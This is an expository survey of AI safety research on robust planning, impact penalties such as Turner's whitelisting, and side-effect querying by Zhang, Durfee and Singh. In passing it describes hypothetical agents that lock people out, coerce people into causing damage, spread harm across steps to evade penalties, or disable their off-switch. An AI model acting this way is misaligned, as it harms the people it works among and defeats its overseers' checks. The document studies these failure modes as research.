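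*Conditional value at risk* lies between the average and the worst case. It is the average over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a parameter α for the share of outcomes to leave out, so α = 0.95 keeps the worst 5 per cent. If *w* is spread evenly between 0 and *W*, its average over the worst outcomes is (1 + α)*W*/2, and the robot goes around when

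*W* > 2*d* / (1 + α)

At α = 0 the threshold is 2*d*, and it falls towards *d* as α approaches 1. The measure can also be used when the penalty has no upper limit, if very large values are rare enough. Under an exponential prior, for instance, the worst 5 per cent of penalties average about four times the overall mean, so with *d* = 4 the robot would go around only if the mean were above about 1.

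Brown and colleagues let the user mix this measure with the ordinary average:

λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk)

They want λ to depend on the job. A self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern faces less risk. They criticise worst-case planning for avoiding a patch of red flooring because it might be lava.

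One experiment used a small grid of white and red cells. A demonstrator kept to the white cells, which suggested that red was worse but didn't show by how much. The agent also had to plan from cells the demonstrator had never visited, where the shortest way out crossed red. With λ = 1, it took the shortcut. With λ = 0, it still crossed one red cell, because white cells probably had a penalty too, so a long detour over them was also risky.

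The researchers then scored each policy by how much better or worse it did than the demonstrator. The agent now avoided red completely at λ = 0 and became more willing to take the shortcut as λ rose. Because the demonstrator had never touched red, a policy that crossed it did far worse than the demonstrator under any reward that made red terrible. Measuring regret against a cautious demonstrator made this agent more cautious, whereas measuring it against the best available plan makes the laundry robot less cautious.

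In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) use *k-of-N*, a close relative of conditional value at risk. The agent draws *N* possible rewards and plans for the average of the *k* worst. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards for naming handwritten digits. The reward was 1 for the right digit, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.25 for an eleventh action that amounts to asking for help. The networks' predictions agreed for the digits and the help action, but not for unfamiliar images.

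The researchers then tested pictures of clothing and letters. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help on fewer than 2 per cent of the clothing images. An agent that planned for the worst of 20 samples asked for help on 89 per cent of the clothing and 68 per cent of the letters, but on only 2 per cent of familiar digits. Most of the letters it answered without help look like digits, such as *o* and *s*.

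These figures come from planning for each image separately. When the agent planned for all the clothing images together, it asked for help on only 29 per cent of them, because the sample that was worst for the whole collection was not necessarily the worst for a given image. The per-step and whole-route rules in Lavaland differ for the same reason.

For a novel effect, these methods depend on the prior, as inverse reward design does. The networks' prior is implicit and comes from how their weights were initialized and trained. For the dominoes, an engineer who replaces maximin with conditional value at risk has to justify a whole distribution over the penalty instead of a ceiling on it.

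### Comparing the rules as the user answers questions

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compared maximin with minimax regret on 20 random Markov decision processes, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. The agent began with an upper and a lower bound on each reward. It could then ask a simulated user whether a particular reward was at least the midpoint of its bounds, and either answer halved the range.

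After each answer, the agent computed a new policy, using maximin in some runs and minimax regret in others. In half the procedures, it asked about the reward with the widest range. In the rest, it also considered how much each reward mattered to its current policy or to the rival policy that could outperform it by the most. The researchers measured *true regret*, the shortfall from the best policy under the real reward, which the agent did not know.

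The policies that minimised regret had much lower true regret than the maximin policies. With the targeted questions, they were nearly optimal after fewer than 50 answers, and proving a policy optimal took fewer than 100 on average. Except in the early stages, they also had better worst-case values than the maximin policies, because the questions used with them had removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

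In a more realistic test, the agent shared computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Minimax regret with targeted questions brought true regret almost to zero after 200 answers. The agent had asked about 12 per cent of the combinations, compared with just over 68 per cent under maximin.

In the random problems, the researchers drew the true rewards uniformly from a fixed interval, so the rewards were seldom the worst possible. This favours minimax regret, which in the hall example makes the same choice as expected value when the penalty is uniformly distributed. If a few unknown rewards had been disastrous and the rest harmless, maximin might have done better.

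The same kind of question would help in the hall. Suppose *d* = 4 and *W* = 20, and the dominoes in fact don't matter. The robot asks whether the penalty is at least 10, and then whether it is at least 5. After two answers of "no", the ceiling is 5 and the minimax-regret robot goes through. The maximin robot needs a third "no", which lowers the ceiling to 2.5.

Minimax regret took far more computation than maximin. Regan and Boutilier could find a maximin policy by solving a pair of linear programs. For minimax regret they needed mixed-integer programs with a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, and they could solve these exactly only for small problems. Allowing fractional values for those variables made the calculation much faster, with an average error well under 10 per cent. Each calculation for the servers then took less than three seconds.

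One obstacle to minimizing regret is that regret compares whole plans under a single reward. Rigter and colleagues show how to compute it one step at a time, but their method is exact only if the unknowns at different steps are independent. The penalty for toppling dominoes presumably doesn't change from one room to the next. A planner that lets it change at every step guards against combinations of penalties that can't occur, so it may be too cautious.

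Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that the problem is NP-hard even for a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. They also consider preparing several policies in advance and choosing between them once the true environment is known. Going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often bringing it close to zero. Likewise, a laundry robot that has both routes ready and learns *w* before it sets off has no regret, whichever rule it would otherwise have used.

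### Worst-case planning from expert demonstrations

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, apply maximin to rewards learned from experts. They assume an expert's policy scores within some margin ε of the best possible, keep every reward for which that is true, and plan for the worst of them. Unlike inverse reward design, the method needs no prior and applies one reward to the whole task instead of picking the worst at each step.

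In their example, an expert takes the upper of two routes. The two basic rewards, *w*₁ and *w*₂, both fit what the expert did because ε is 25.

| | Under *w*₁ | Under *w*₂ | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top route | 100 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

Maximin and minimax regret both choose the bottom route. Apprenticeship learning, in which the agent tries to do at least as well as the expert under every reward, chooses the top route because the bottom one is 10 points worse under *w*₁. Worst-case planning against Brown and colleagues' demonstrator baseline would also choose the top route, because copying the expert can never score below zero.

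Huang and colleagues tested the method in a grid world. The expert's map had four types of terrain, with penalties of at most 0.5 per square, and the agent's larger map had a fifth. The maximin agent never entered the fifth terrain and otherwise favoured the same terrains as the expert. When the researchers added a 10 per cent chance of moving in a random direction, the agent kept further away from the unknown squares, though it occasionally slipped onto one.

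The paper assumes that every weight lies between −1 and 1, so the unseen terrain could be at least twice as bad as anything the expert had crossed. The range is also symmetric, so by the earlier calculation an agent minimising regret over it would tend to take a shortcut across the unseen terrain. The safe behaviour therefore depended on both the range and the choice of maximin.

Another test used a cart that has to balance a pole while moving along a track. A blue zone on the left lost points and a yellow zone on the right earned them, but the agent wasn't told what either was worth. Expert A had practised with only the blue zone and stayed to the right. Trained on expert A alone, the agent avoided both zones, so its caution kept it away from a reward. Expert B had practised with only the yellow zone and entered it freely. Trained on both experts, the agent ranged further to the right, because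 expert B's demonstration had shown that the yellow zone was safe to enter.

### What critics object to

Maximin ignores how likely the worst case is and whether the robot can do anything about it. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that one scenario in which every option goes badly can determine the decision. Suppose the owner may turn out to hate having a robot in the hall at all. Going through would then be worth −50 and going around −49, compared with 10 and 6 if the owner doesn't mind. Under maximin, the robot goes around, giving up 4 points in the ordinary case to gain 1 in a case where both options are terrible. Under minimax regret, it goes through, because the largest possible regret is 1 for going through and 4 for going around.

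Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret gave 0.329. Picking an option at random would have cost 0.5 on average, so in these problems both rules did much better than chance and differed little from each other.

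Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, which can be an advantage because averages can hide rare failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers agents that learn a proxy goal which matches the intended goal in most training environments. A policy that fails in one environment in a thousand loses little average reward but may have large regret in that environment. The paper proves that approximately maximising expected value can leave an agent with the wrong goal, while approximately minimising the largest expected regret cannot. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust, but they did not always find the minimax regret policy.

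A robot that knows the probabilities only roughly can still use what it knows. Anderson and Zachary describe planning for the worst probabilities within a permitted set. If the owner is sure that the chance of the full penalty *W* is at most 10 per cent, and the penalty is otherwise zero, the highest possible average penalty is *W*/10. The robot then goes around only when *W* exceeds 10*d*. With *d* = 4, it would go through the dominoes even at *W* = 20.

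Under minimax regret, adding an option that the robot won't choose can change its choice between the others, a fault that maximin does not share. When *d* = 4 and *W* = 6, the minimax-regret robot goes through. Now suppose it could also build a barrier around the dominoes, which would be worth 9 if the dominoes matter as much as possible and 2 if they don't matter.

| | Value if *w* = 0 | Value if *w* = 6 | Regret without barrier | Regret with barrier |
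|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Around | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Barrier | 2 | 9 | – | 8 |

The robot doesn't build the barrier, but it now goes around. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which removing an option breaks a tie between two that remain, and notes that this cannot happen under maximin. A household robot's treatment of a novel effect may therefore depend on which other plans its software happened to generate. Anderson and Zachary warn that when the options are bids from competing firms, the firms could exploit this dependence.

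Defenders of minimax regret reply that only some additions can have this effect. *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every case never changes the choice. The barrier mattered because it would have been the best plan if the dominoes were precious. This is arguably relevant, because it shows how much the robot would give up by flattening them. But the robot learns nothing new from the barrier about whether the dominoes are precious, which is what it needs to know.

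Both rules depend on which weights the engineer includes. Anderson and Zachary show that when a decision consists of setting *n* continuous quantities, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner lists. Planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore be relying on a few equally arbitrary scenarios. In Huang and colleagues' example, assuming that the expert is perfect would rule out *w*₂ and make the top route the safe choice.

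A ceiling on the penalty may be easier to obtain than a probability. An owner who doesn't know how likely the robot is to meet something fragile may still know that nothing left on the hall floor is worth more than 50 points. That figure works for the things the owner had in mind when giving it, but if a visitor leaves a violin in the hall, the robot will plan with a ceiling that is far too low.

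## Whitelisting the changes an agent may make to objects

An engineer who can't guess what a visitor's violin is worth could instead list the changes a robot may make and penalise every other change. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher writing as TurnTrout, proposed this method in *Worrying about the Vase* in June 2018 and called it *whitelisting*. The engineer needs only examples of acceptable changes, not examples of damage or a prior over the violin's value. Turner hoped that a small number of examples would be enough.

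### How the agent scores a change

The agent divides what it perceives into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one might be. To build the list, someone shows it videos of acceptable changes, such as a dirty floor becoming a clean floor, and the agent records each change as a pair of categories. While it works, it compares its probabilities for every object before and after each step. If probability has moved between categories in a way that isn't on the list, the agent subtracts a penalty from its ordinary reward in proportion to the amount that moved.

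Suppose the laundry robot knocks a vase off a shelf:

| | Intact vase | Broken vase |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| After | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The robot has shifted 0.90 of its probability from "intact vase" to "broken vase". If that change isn't on the list, the penalty is 0.90 × *k*, where *k* is a multiplier the engineer chooses. If mopping shifts 0.90 from "dirty floor" to "clean floor", the penalty is zero because that change is on the list.

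The multiplier *k* works much like the ceiling *W* did under maximin. The robot will take a detour that loses 4 points to spare the vase only if 0.9*k* exceeds 4, so *k* has to be above about 4.4. Turner sees this trade-off as an advantage over a strict ban, because the agent can still act when every option has some unlisted effect. But the same multiplier applies to every change that isn't on the list, so the robot is penalized as much for crumpling a leaflet as for smashing the violin.

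Each entry on the whitelist permits a change in one direction only, so permission to mend a broken vase does not include permission to break it again. Measures based only on how far the world has moved from its original state penalise mending a vase as heavily as breaking one.

The list also permits chains of approved changes. If an owner has approved turning new shirts into worn ones by washing them, and worn shirts into rags, the robot incurs no penalty for washing a new shirt until it is a rag. Turner thinks this is right in principle, since someone who accepts both steps should not reject the result. The owner may still object to losing the shirt, so whoever writes the list has to consider combinations of changes as well as single entries.

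Because the penalty applies to beliefs, an agent can also incur it when nothing in the world has changed. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to hold a vase or a clock. When the robot opens it and sees a clock, the 50% probability it gave to "vase" moves to "clock". The researcher Abram Demski, commenting on *Worrying about the Vase*, warned that penalizing shifts in probability can give an agent a reason to learn as little as possible. Turner had noticed this too, but treated it as part of the wider problem of getting agents to want accurate beliefs.

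### Distance to the nearest permitted change

A list of exact pairs grows quickly. Five colours of tile allow 20 different repaintings, and a demonstrator is unlikely to show them all. Turner therefore sketched a second version that works on a learned representation, in which each object is a point *z* and similar objects should lie close together. The agent records the start and end points of each change it has seen. It then scores a new change, from *z*₁ to *z*₂, by its distance from the nearest recorded one:

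min over recorded changes (*s*, *e*) of [distance(*z*₁, *s*) + distance(*z*₂, *e*)]

For example, suppose the representation has two numbers, one for the kind of object and one for how dirty it is. The only recorded change is washing a plate, from (0, 5) to (0, 0). Washing a saucer, from (1, 5) to (1, 0), scores 1 + 1 = 2. Washing a silk scarf, from (10, 5) to (10, 0), scores 20. This replaces the yes-or-no rule with a graded default, in which a change scores higher the less it resembles a permitted one.

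The score measures how closely a change resembles a recorded one, regardless of how small the change is. If a speck of dust moves a clean saucer from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), the formula gives about 6, three times the score for washing a dirty saucer, because the nearest recorded change starts with a dirty plate. An engineer could reduce this to about 2 by also recording that a clean plate may stay as it is.

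The list also distinguishes a permitted change from its reverse less clearly when the states before and after the change look alike. A commenter on Turner's post asked how an agent that controls traffic lights could generalise sensibly from a list without treating "red to green" as permission for "green to red". Under the distance formula, reversing a recorded change scores twice the distance between the two states. If red and green lights are only 0.5 apart, the reversal scores 1, half as much as washing the saucer. Turner conceded that he didn't see how to expect reasonable generalisation in such cases.

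### A hundred small grids

Turner tested the version with categories in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, none larger than 5 by 5 squares. The agents' reward was for reaching a goal quickly and included no penalty for breaking things. To simulate imperfect recognition, he drew the agent's confidence in each object's true category from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and varied the standard deviation from 0 to 0.175.

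An ordinary Q-learning agent, which learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to, broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of noise, the whitelisting agent completed every level and broke nothing. As the noise increased, it failed up to 10 of the 100 levels, whereas the Q-learning agent never failed one.

The test shows that the penalty works when the harm is a change of category and recognition is moderately unreliable. The Q-learning agent is a weak baseline because its reward gave it no reason to avoid the vases, so an agent with almost any penalty on breakage would have done better. The results also cover only broken objects and failed levels, so they give little idea of how much less work an agent would get done if its task required harmless changes missing from the whitelist.

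A shadow might lower the agent's confidence that it sees an intact vase from 0.95 to 0.80, so Turner's method reduces the penalty according to how likely it is that noise caused the shift. He points out that an agent could exploit this by working slowly. A robot that moves 0.90 of the probability in one step receives the full penalty, but if it spreads the damage over 90 steps of 0.01 each, every step looks like noise and the penalty is reduced.

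Later in 2018, Turner considered seven other small grid tests. He judged that whitelisting would pass only one, in which the agent has to walk around a vase, unless the list was written for these tests. With a suitable list, he expected it to pass five. It would still fail a test in which the agent can disable its own off-switch, and another in which the agent can push a box irretrievably into a corner, because pushing the box doesn't change its category.

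### Missing entries and missing categories

According to *Worrying about the Vase*, an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour. This is plausible for some cases. Suppose an agent has to find the shortest path of blue tiles and comes across a can of blue spray paint. An agent without a whitelist may learn to paint the red tiles blue. The whitelisting agent incurs a penalty for this, even if nobody foresaw it, because "red tile to blue tile" isn't on the list.

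But the argument depends on the agent's categories. Turner assumes that the agent can divide the world into separate objects, that its categories capture most harms at least indirectly, and that those categories stay the same. He says he isn't claiming that these assumptions hold.

Turner's example of a harm outside the categories is an erased hard drive. If the robot erases the owner's files by passing a powerful magnet over the drive, it is still as sure as before that the object is a hard drive, so the penalty is zero. Adding a category for erased drives would cover this case, but the robot would have to examine a drive's contents to use it, and Turner sees no sensible way to represent such information even in a learned space.

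Likewise, the list protects the dominoes in the hall only if the robot has a category for standing rows. The method doesn't directly penalise moving things either, so the robot could carry a domino to the attic and leave it there. When someone raised a similar worry, Turner replied that harmful movements tend to cause unlisted changes later, as moving a person into space without a suit would. A commenter answered that people often drop things where nobody can get them back, and Turner agreed that this deserved more thought.

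Categories can also change after the engineer has approved the list. Suppose the robot recognises a tiled floor as one object, and "floor to loose tiles" isn't on the list. Prying up the floor then incurs a penalty. Later the robot learns a more detailed and perhaps more accurate model, in which the floor consists of 200 tiles. Each tile is still a tile after the robot pries it up, so the penalty disappears even though nobody has edited the list.

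A commenter on Turner's 2019 *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argued that concepts such as "vase" don't become meaningless when an agent's model changes, because the agent can translate them. Under a translated list, 200 tiles laid as a floor would have to stay that way. But something has to translate every entry correctly. Turner had first hoped to require that the same world get the same score under the old and new descriptions, but he thought it would be hard to prove that a whitelist survives the change, even given the correct mapping.

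### Clinginess and stasis

The claim that a missing entry only makes the agent miss an opportunity is even harder to defend when the agent shares its surroundings with people. The basic penalty applies to every unlisted change the agent observes, whoever causes it. Turner calls an agent *clingy* if it both avoids having effects itself and stops other people from having them, and he says that whitelisting agents are clingy.

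Suppose the owner is about to eat a sandwich and nobody has put "sandwich to crumbs" on the list. If the robot lets this happen, 0.90 of the probability moves and the penalty is 0.9*k*. Locking the kitchen loses the robot 2 points in time, so it locks the kitchen whenever *k* is above about 2.2. The robot spares the vase only when *k* is above 4.4, so any multiplier large enough to protect the vase also makes the robot lock the kitchen to stop the owner from eating the sandwich.

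A more powerful agent might find it easiest to protect all the relevant objects from any change before starting its task. A gap in the whitelist then gives the agent a reason to intervene, which is worse than a missed opportunity.

Demski considered clinginess the most damning of the faults Turner had listed. He thought that adding a safeguard to an agent that already behaves well should not make it behave badly, and whitelisting fails this test. He also argued that a penalty on only immediate effects gives the agent no reason to keep the vases from falling over after it has finished, while a penalty on long-term effects may lead it to try to hold everything still, or to cure a patient of a fatal disease and then kill the patient, because a survivor would go on to cause many unlisted changes.

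### Penalising only what the agent caused

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, suggested in the same discussion that the agent should be penalized only for unlisted changes that it caused and that would not have happened by default. To find these, it would simulate what would have happened if it had done nothing, or use a causal model. The owner would have eaten the sandwich anyway, so the robot is not penalized for it and has no reason to lock the kitchen. Turner's post had mentioned a similar idea, in which each kind of change has a quota equal to the number of such changes that would have occurred without the agent.

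Turner replied that a basic comparison of this sort would not be enough, because people react to what the agent does. Suppose the robot clears the hall and a child, who now has room to play football, breaks a lamp. The lamp would not have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot is penalized for the child's decision. It could avoid the penalty by keeping the child out of the hall.

He addressed this two weeks later in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. One proposal was to let people in the simulation act as if they had seen the agent carry out its plan, while the agent does nothing. This accounts for people changing their minds, but it fails when the agent's action makes a person's action possible. If the agent pushes a vase towards someone who then breaks it, the simulated person cannot reach the vase, so the agent still gets the blame.

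In his final proposal, the agent runs two simulations for each step of its plan. In one, it follows the plan through that step and then stops. In the other, it stops just before that step. An effect that appears only in the first simulation counts against the agent, provided that it also appears when the agent carries out the whole plan. Without this second condition, the agent would be penalized for pushing a vase off a table and catching it, because the vase breaks in the simulation that stops after the push.

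Turner concluded that this removes clinginess, because the agent is penalized for its own effects and not for other people's. The calculation requires an agent that can identify everyone relevant and predict them perfectly, which he assumed to see what an ideal solution would look like. The solution still had a serious fault, because an agent that isn't penalized for what people do can avoid penalties by getting them to do its damage, for instance by threatening them. Turner found no way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who decides to break it, unless somebody first judges which kinds of influence are acceptable. He therefore suspected a trade-off between agents that restrict people and agents that manipulate them.

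Krakovna doubted that holding the agent responsible for people's reactions must lead to stasis, because freezing people is a large effect too. A penalty for such reactions might instead discourage the agent from influencing people unduly. Turner answered that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to undo whatever it had achieved.

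She also raised the case of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, which breaks the vase several steps later. By then, the vase would break even if the agent stopped, so a step-by-step comparison might miss the damage. Turner explained that both simulations continue indefinitely, so the breakage counts once, at the step when the agent put the vase on the belt. But he agreed that predicting such consequences is a lot to ask of an agent. A real agent with a limited model could therefore still escape penalties for delayed damage.

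### Why Turner moved on

Krakovna worried that whitelisting would keep agents from finding useful solutions that nobody had foreseen, though she thought it would help if the agent could ask to extend its whitelist. Turner thought this failure would be fairly benign if the agent could make such requests. He was more concerned that an intelligent agent would pursue its goal through permitted changes or technicalities in how it recognised objects. By September 2018 he had stopped trying to repair the whitelist and proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals.

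He had come to think that the problem started with describing impact as a set of effects on the world. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he gave himself three minutes to find cases where a person would feel a large impact but a rule about object identities would detect little or none. His list included losing one's keys, failing an important exam and going blind. Conversely, rearranging unreachable stars would be a huge physical change but make no difference to anyone. He now thought that events matter to people when they change what those people can achieve, and that the field's many vase examples, including his own, were a symptom of the wrong approach.

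This explains why a list of object changes will always have gaps, but it doesn't immediately give an engineer a better method. A commenter objected that an agent would need a detailed understanding of human values to judge whether an action affects what people can achieve, whereas changes to the world seem easier to calculate. Turner replied that he was describing why people find things impactful, and had not yet said what to build. Whitelisting avoids most of that difficulty because the engineer only has to supply acceptable changes and suitable categories. Whitelisting's main faults would matter much less in a workshop where the robot works alone on a few known kinds of object.

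Later research pursued attainable utility preservation. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended it to large random environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to simple rules. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2022), a review of existing approaches, cites Turner for attainable utility and does not mention whitelisting. It does cite a method that Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed independently in 2018. Their method also starts from what an agent may change, but it lists features of the state instead of changes between kinds of object.

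## Locking every feature until the user clears it

Krakovna pointed out that a whitelist would restrict an agent less if the agent could ask for additions. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) worked out how an agent could choose what to ask. Their agent changes only what the user has explicitly cleared, so it doesn't need to estimate how bad a novel effect might be. It asks only about changes that could help with its task.

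### The lock

In this method, a state is a list of features, such as the agent's position, whether each door is open and whether the carpet is clean. The agent divides the features into three groups:

- *Free* features are those it knows it may change, such as its own position.
- *Locked* features are those it knows it must not change, such as the condition of a priceless vase.
- *Unknown* features are the rest. The user would have an answer for each of them, but lacked the time, patience or foresight to give it.

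Until the user clears an unknown feature, the agent treats it as locked. It finds the best policy under this rule by *linear programming*, a standard way of maximising a sum subject to linear constraints. For every state *s* and action *a*, the planner chooses a number *x*(*s*, *a*), which is how often the agent should expect to take that action in that state. Later visits count for less if the discount factor γ is below 1. With *r* for the reward, the planner maximises

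the sum over all *s* and *a* of *x*(*s*, *a*) × *r*(*s*, *a*)

subject to these constraints:

- For every state *s*′, the total of *x*(*s*′, *a*) over all actions equals γ times the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) × *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) over all *s* and *a*, plus 1 if *s*′ is the starting state. *T* is the probability that the action leads to *s*′.
- *x*(*s*, *a*) = 0 in every state *s* where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

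The constraint on totals keeps the plan consistent by letting the agent act only in a state where it started or arrived. The constraint at zero is the lock. No reward can outweigh it, whereas Turner's penalty had a multiplier, so a large enough reward could outweigh that. A laundry robot would take any detour, however long, around a row of dominoes the user hadn't cleared it to disturb, and would leave the laundry where it was if there were no detour.

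The program always finds the best permitted policy if there is one, but it can become very large. A grid of 36 squares with ten carpets, each clean or dirty, gives 36 × 1,024 = 36,864 states. Faster approximate planners exist, but Zhang and colleagues warn that these may not guarantee safety.

### Four routes to a switch

In the paper's example, an agent in the bottom left corner of a map has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. Door d1 is open, doors d2 and d3 are closed, and the carpet is clean. The task implies that the agent may change its own position and the switch. It doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, open or close the doors, or move any of three boxes, which might hold something fragile. It has four candidate routes, listed here from quickest to slowest:

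| Route | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|
| 1. Across the carpet | carpet |
| 2. Through d1, moving box b1, then through d2 | b1, d2 |
| 3. Through d1, moving box b2, then through d2 | b2, d2 |
| 4. Through d1, around all the boxes, then through d2 | d2 |

The agent never needs to ask about box b3 or door d3, because the best remaining route leaves both alone whatever the user allows or forbids elsewhere.

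Zhang and colleagues make this precise with *dominating policies*. A dominating policy is the best policy for some possible set of answers from the user. An unknown feature is *relevant* if at least one dominating policy changes it. The agent could find all of these by planning separately for each of the 128 ways of locking some of the seven carpets, boxes and doors. Their algorithm avoids most of that work by starting with nothing locked and considering a feature only once some best route has changed it:

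| Locked for the calculation | Best route | Features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | carpet |
| carpet | 2 | b1, d2 |
| carpet, b1 | 3 | b2, d2 |
| carpet, d2 | none | – |
| carpet, b1, b2 | 4 | d2 |

The search finds four relevant features, which can be locked in 16 combinations, but the agent has to plan for only five of those combinations. The other 11 follow from results it already has. For instance, locking b1 alone doesn't affect route 1, so route 1 is still the best. If locking the carpet and d2 leaves no route, locking more features cannot create one.

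The algorithm provably finds every dominating policy. In the worst case, the computation doubles with each additional relevant feature, but even a house full of irrelevant objects adds little.

### Choosing the question

Suppose the agent already has a safe route and wants a better one. It may interrupt the user once, before it moves, to ask about *k* features, and the user says which of these it may change. Let *q* be the set of features in the question and *c* the set that the user would in fact allow. After the answer, the agent can change only features that are in both sets, besides those that were free already. Call the value of its best policy at that point *u*(*q*, *c*). The question's maximum regret is

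the largest value of *u*(*q*′, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*), over all *c* and all other questions *q*′ of the same size

and the agent asks the question for which this is smallest.

A small example can be worked out by hand. Suppose a laundry robot has a safe route of 20 steps and three shortcuts. One takes 8 steps but dirties a rug and moves a stool. Another takes 9 steps and only dirties the rug. The last takes 10 steps and opens a door. The robot can ask about two features. Each cell gives the steps it would take after hearing the answer:

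| Question | User allows rug and stool | User allows only rug | User allows only door | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and stool | 8 | 9 | 20 | 10 |
| Rug and door | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Stool and door | 20 | 20 | 10 | 12 |

The robot asks about the rug and the door. At worst, the user would have allowed changes to the stool, and the robot walks one extra step because it didn't ask. Zhang and colleagues show that checking only cases like this one, in which the user allows exactly the changes that one of the dominating policies would make, is enough to find the worst case.

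Chain of Adversaries, a greedy heuristic that the researchers adapted from work on recommender systems, does badly here. It starts with the shortcut that would save the most steps, the 8-step route, so the robot asks about the rug and the stool and can't also ask about the door. If the user allows only the door, the robot walks 20 steps instead of 10.

With more features, checking every question takes too long, so the algorithm, MMRQ-k, discards many without checking them. For example, the rug-and-stool question does worst when the user allows only the door. Any other question that leaves out the door must do at least as badly in that case, so the robot can skip it.

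### What a poor question costs

The robot uses regret only to choose what to ask. When it acts, everything the user hasn't cleared stays locked. Even if it chooses poorly, asking about the stool and the door, and the user forbids both, it walks 20 steps and damages nothing. The robot can therefore use rough approximations to choose its question. Zhang and colleagues write that "quick and dirty" versions of their algorithms can never harm an agent that starts with a safe policy, though they are less likely to help it.

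A robot that chose its route by minimax regret could go through the dominoes if a ceiling were set too low, but a mistake in Zhang and colleagues' regret calculation only makes the robot slower. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division for language-model agents, in which a fixed security policy blocks actions and a planner looks for ways to need fewer human approvals.

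The 2018 experiment measured how much a well-chosen question is worth. A robot had to cross a 6 by 6 grid from the bottom left corner to a switch in the top right, moving north, east or northeast. Ten carpets lay at random positions, and the robot didn't know whether it could dirty any of them. Crossing a carpet cost nothing, while every other square cost a random amount between 0 and 1. The robot could ask one question about *k* carpets before setting off. The researchers ran 1,500 trials and compared these ways of choosing the question:

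- MMRQ-k
- brute force, which checks every possible question about relevant carpets
- the greedy Chain of Adversaries
- a random choice among relevant carpets
- a random choice among all carpets
- no question

Each method's score was its maximum regret, on a scale where 0 is the best possible question and 1 is a useless one. MMRQ-k always scored the same as brute force, whose computation time grew steeply as *k* rose. The greedy method often found the best question when *k* was small. When *k* approached the number of unknown carpets, almost any question was good. The largest gap between MMRQ-k and the rest came at *k* = 4 with all ten carpets relevant, where there are 210 possible questions.

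This scoring favours MMRQ-k, which minimises the quantity the researchers measured. They also tried expected regret, with a simulated user who allowed each feature with probability *p*. MMRQ-k still beat the greedy method except at extreme values of *p*. Questions rarely help if the user hardly ever says yes, and the greedy method's optimistic assumptions are usually right if the user nearly always does.

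The maps also limited how much the robot could lose by avoiding every carpet. The left column and the top row never had carpets, so the robot always had one safe route. That route takes ten moves, so the robot could never lose much more than 10 points by taking it. The experiment shows how to improve on a safe plan, but doesn't cover the case where the robot has none.

### When no route is known to be safe

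In the original switch example, every route changes something the user hasn't cleared. The lock would prevent harm by keeping the robot in its corner, but the robot couldn't do its task. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with this case by adding a requirement that the robot reach its goal. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user that it cannot do the task safely. It tries to ask as few questions as possible on average, using an assumed probability that the user would allow each change.

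Suppose a robot can reach a switch by opening a door and then crossing either a rug or a mat. One route changes the door and the rug, and the other changes the door and the mat. Once the user has locked at least one feature on each route, the robot has proved that no route is safe. Locking the door alone would be enough, and so would locking both the rug and the mat.

To find a safe route, the robot does the reverse calculation and lists the smallest sets of features that would block every route if the user locked them all. Here there are two such sets, the door alone and the rug together with the mat. Once the user has freed at least one feature in every set, some route must be open. The researchers borrowed these *irreducible infeasible sets* from linear programming, where they help people find which constraints make a problem impossible. An engineer can then remove one of those constraints,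 but the robot has to ask the user, who may refuse.

The next question should make progress towards whichever outcome turns out to be true. The simpler of the paper's two scoring rules gives each feature

(chance it is free) × (share of remaining blocking sets that contain it) + (chance it is locked) × (share of remaining routes that contain it)

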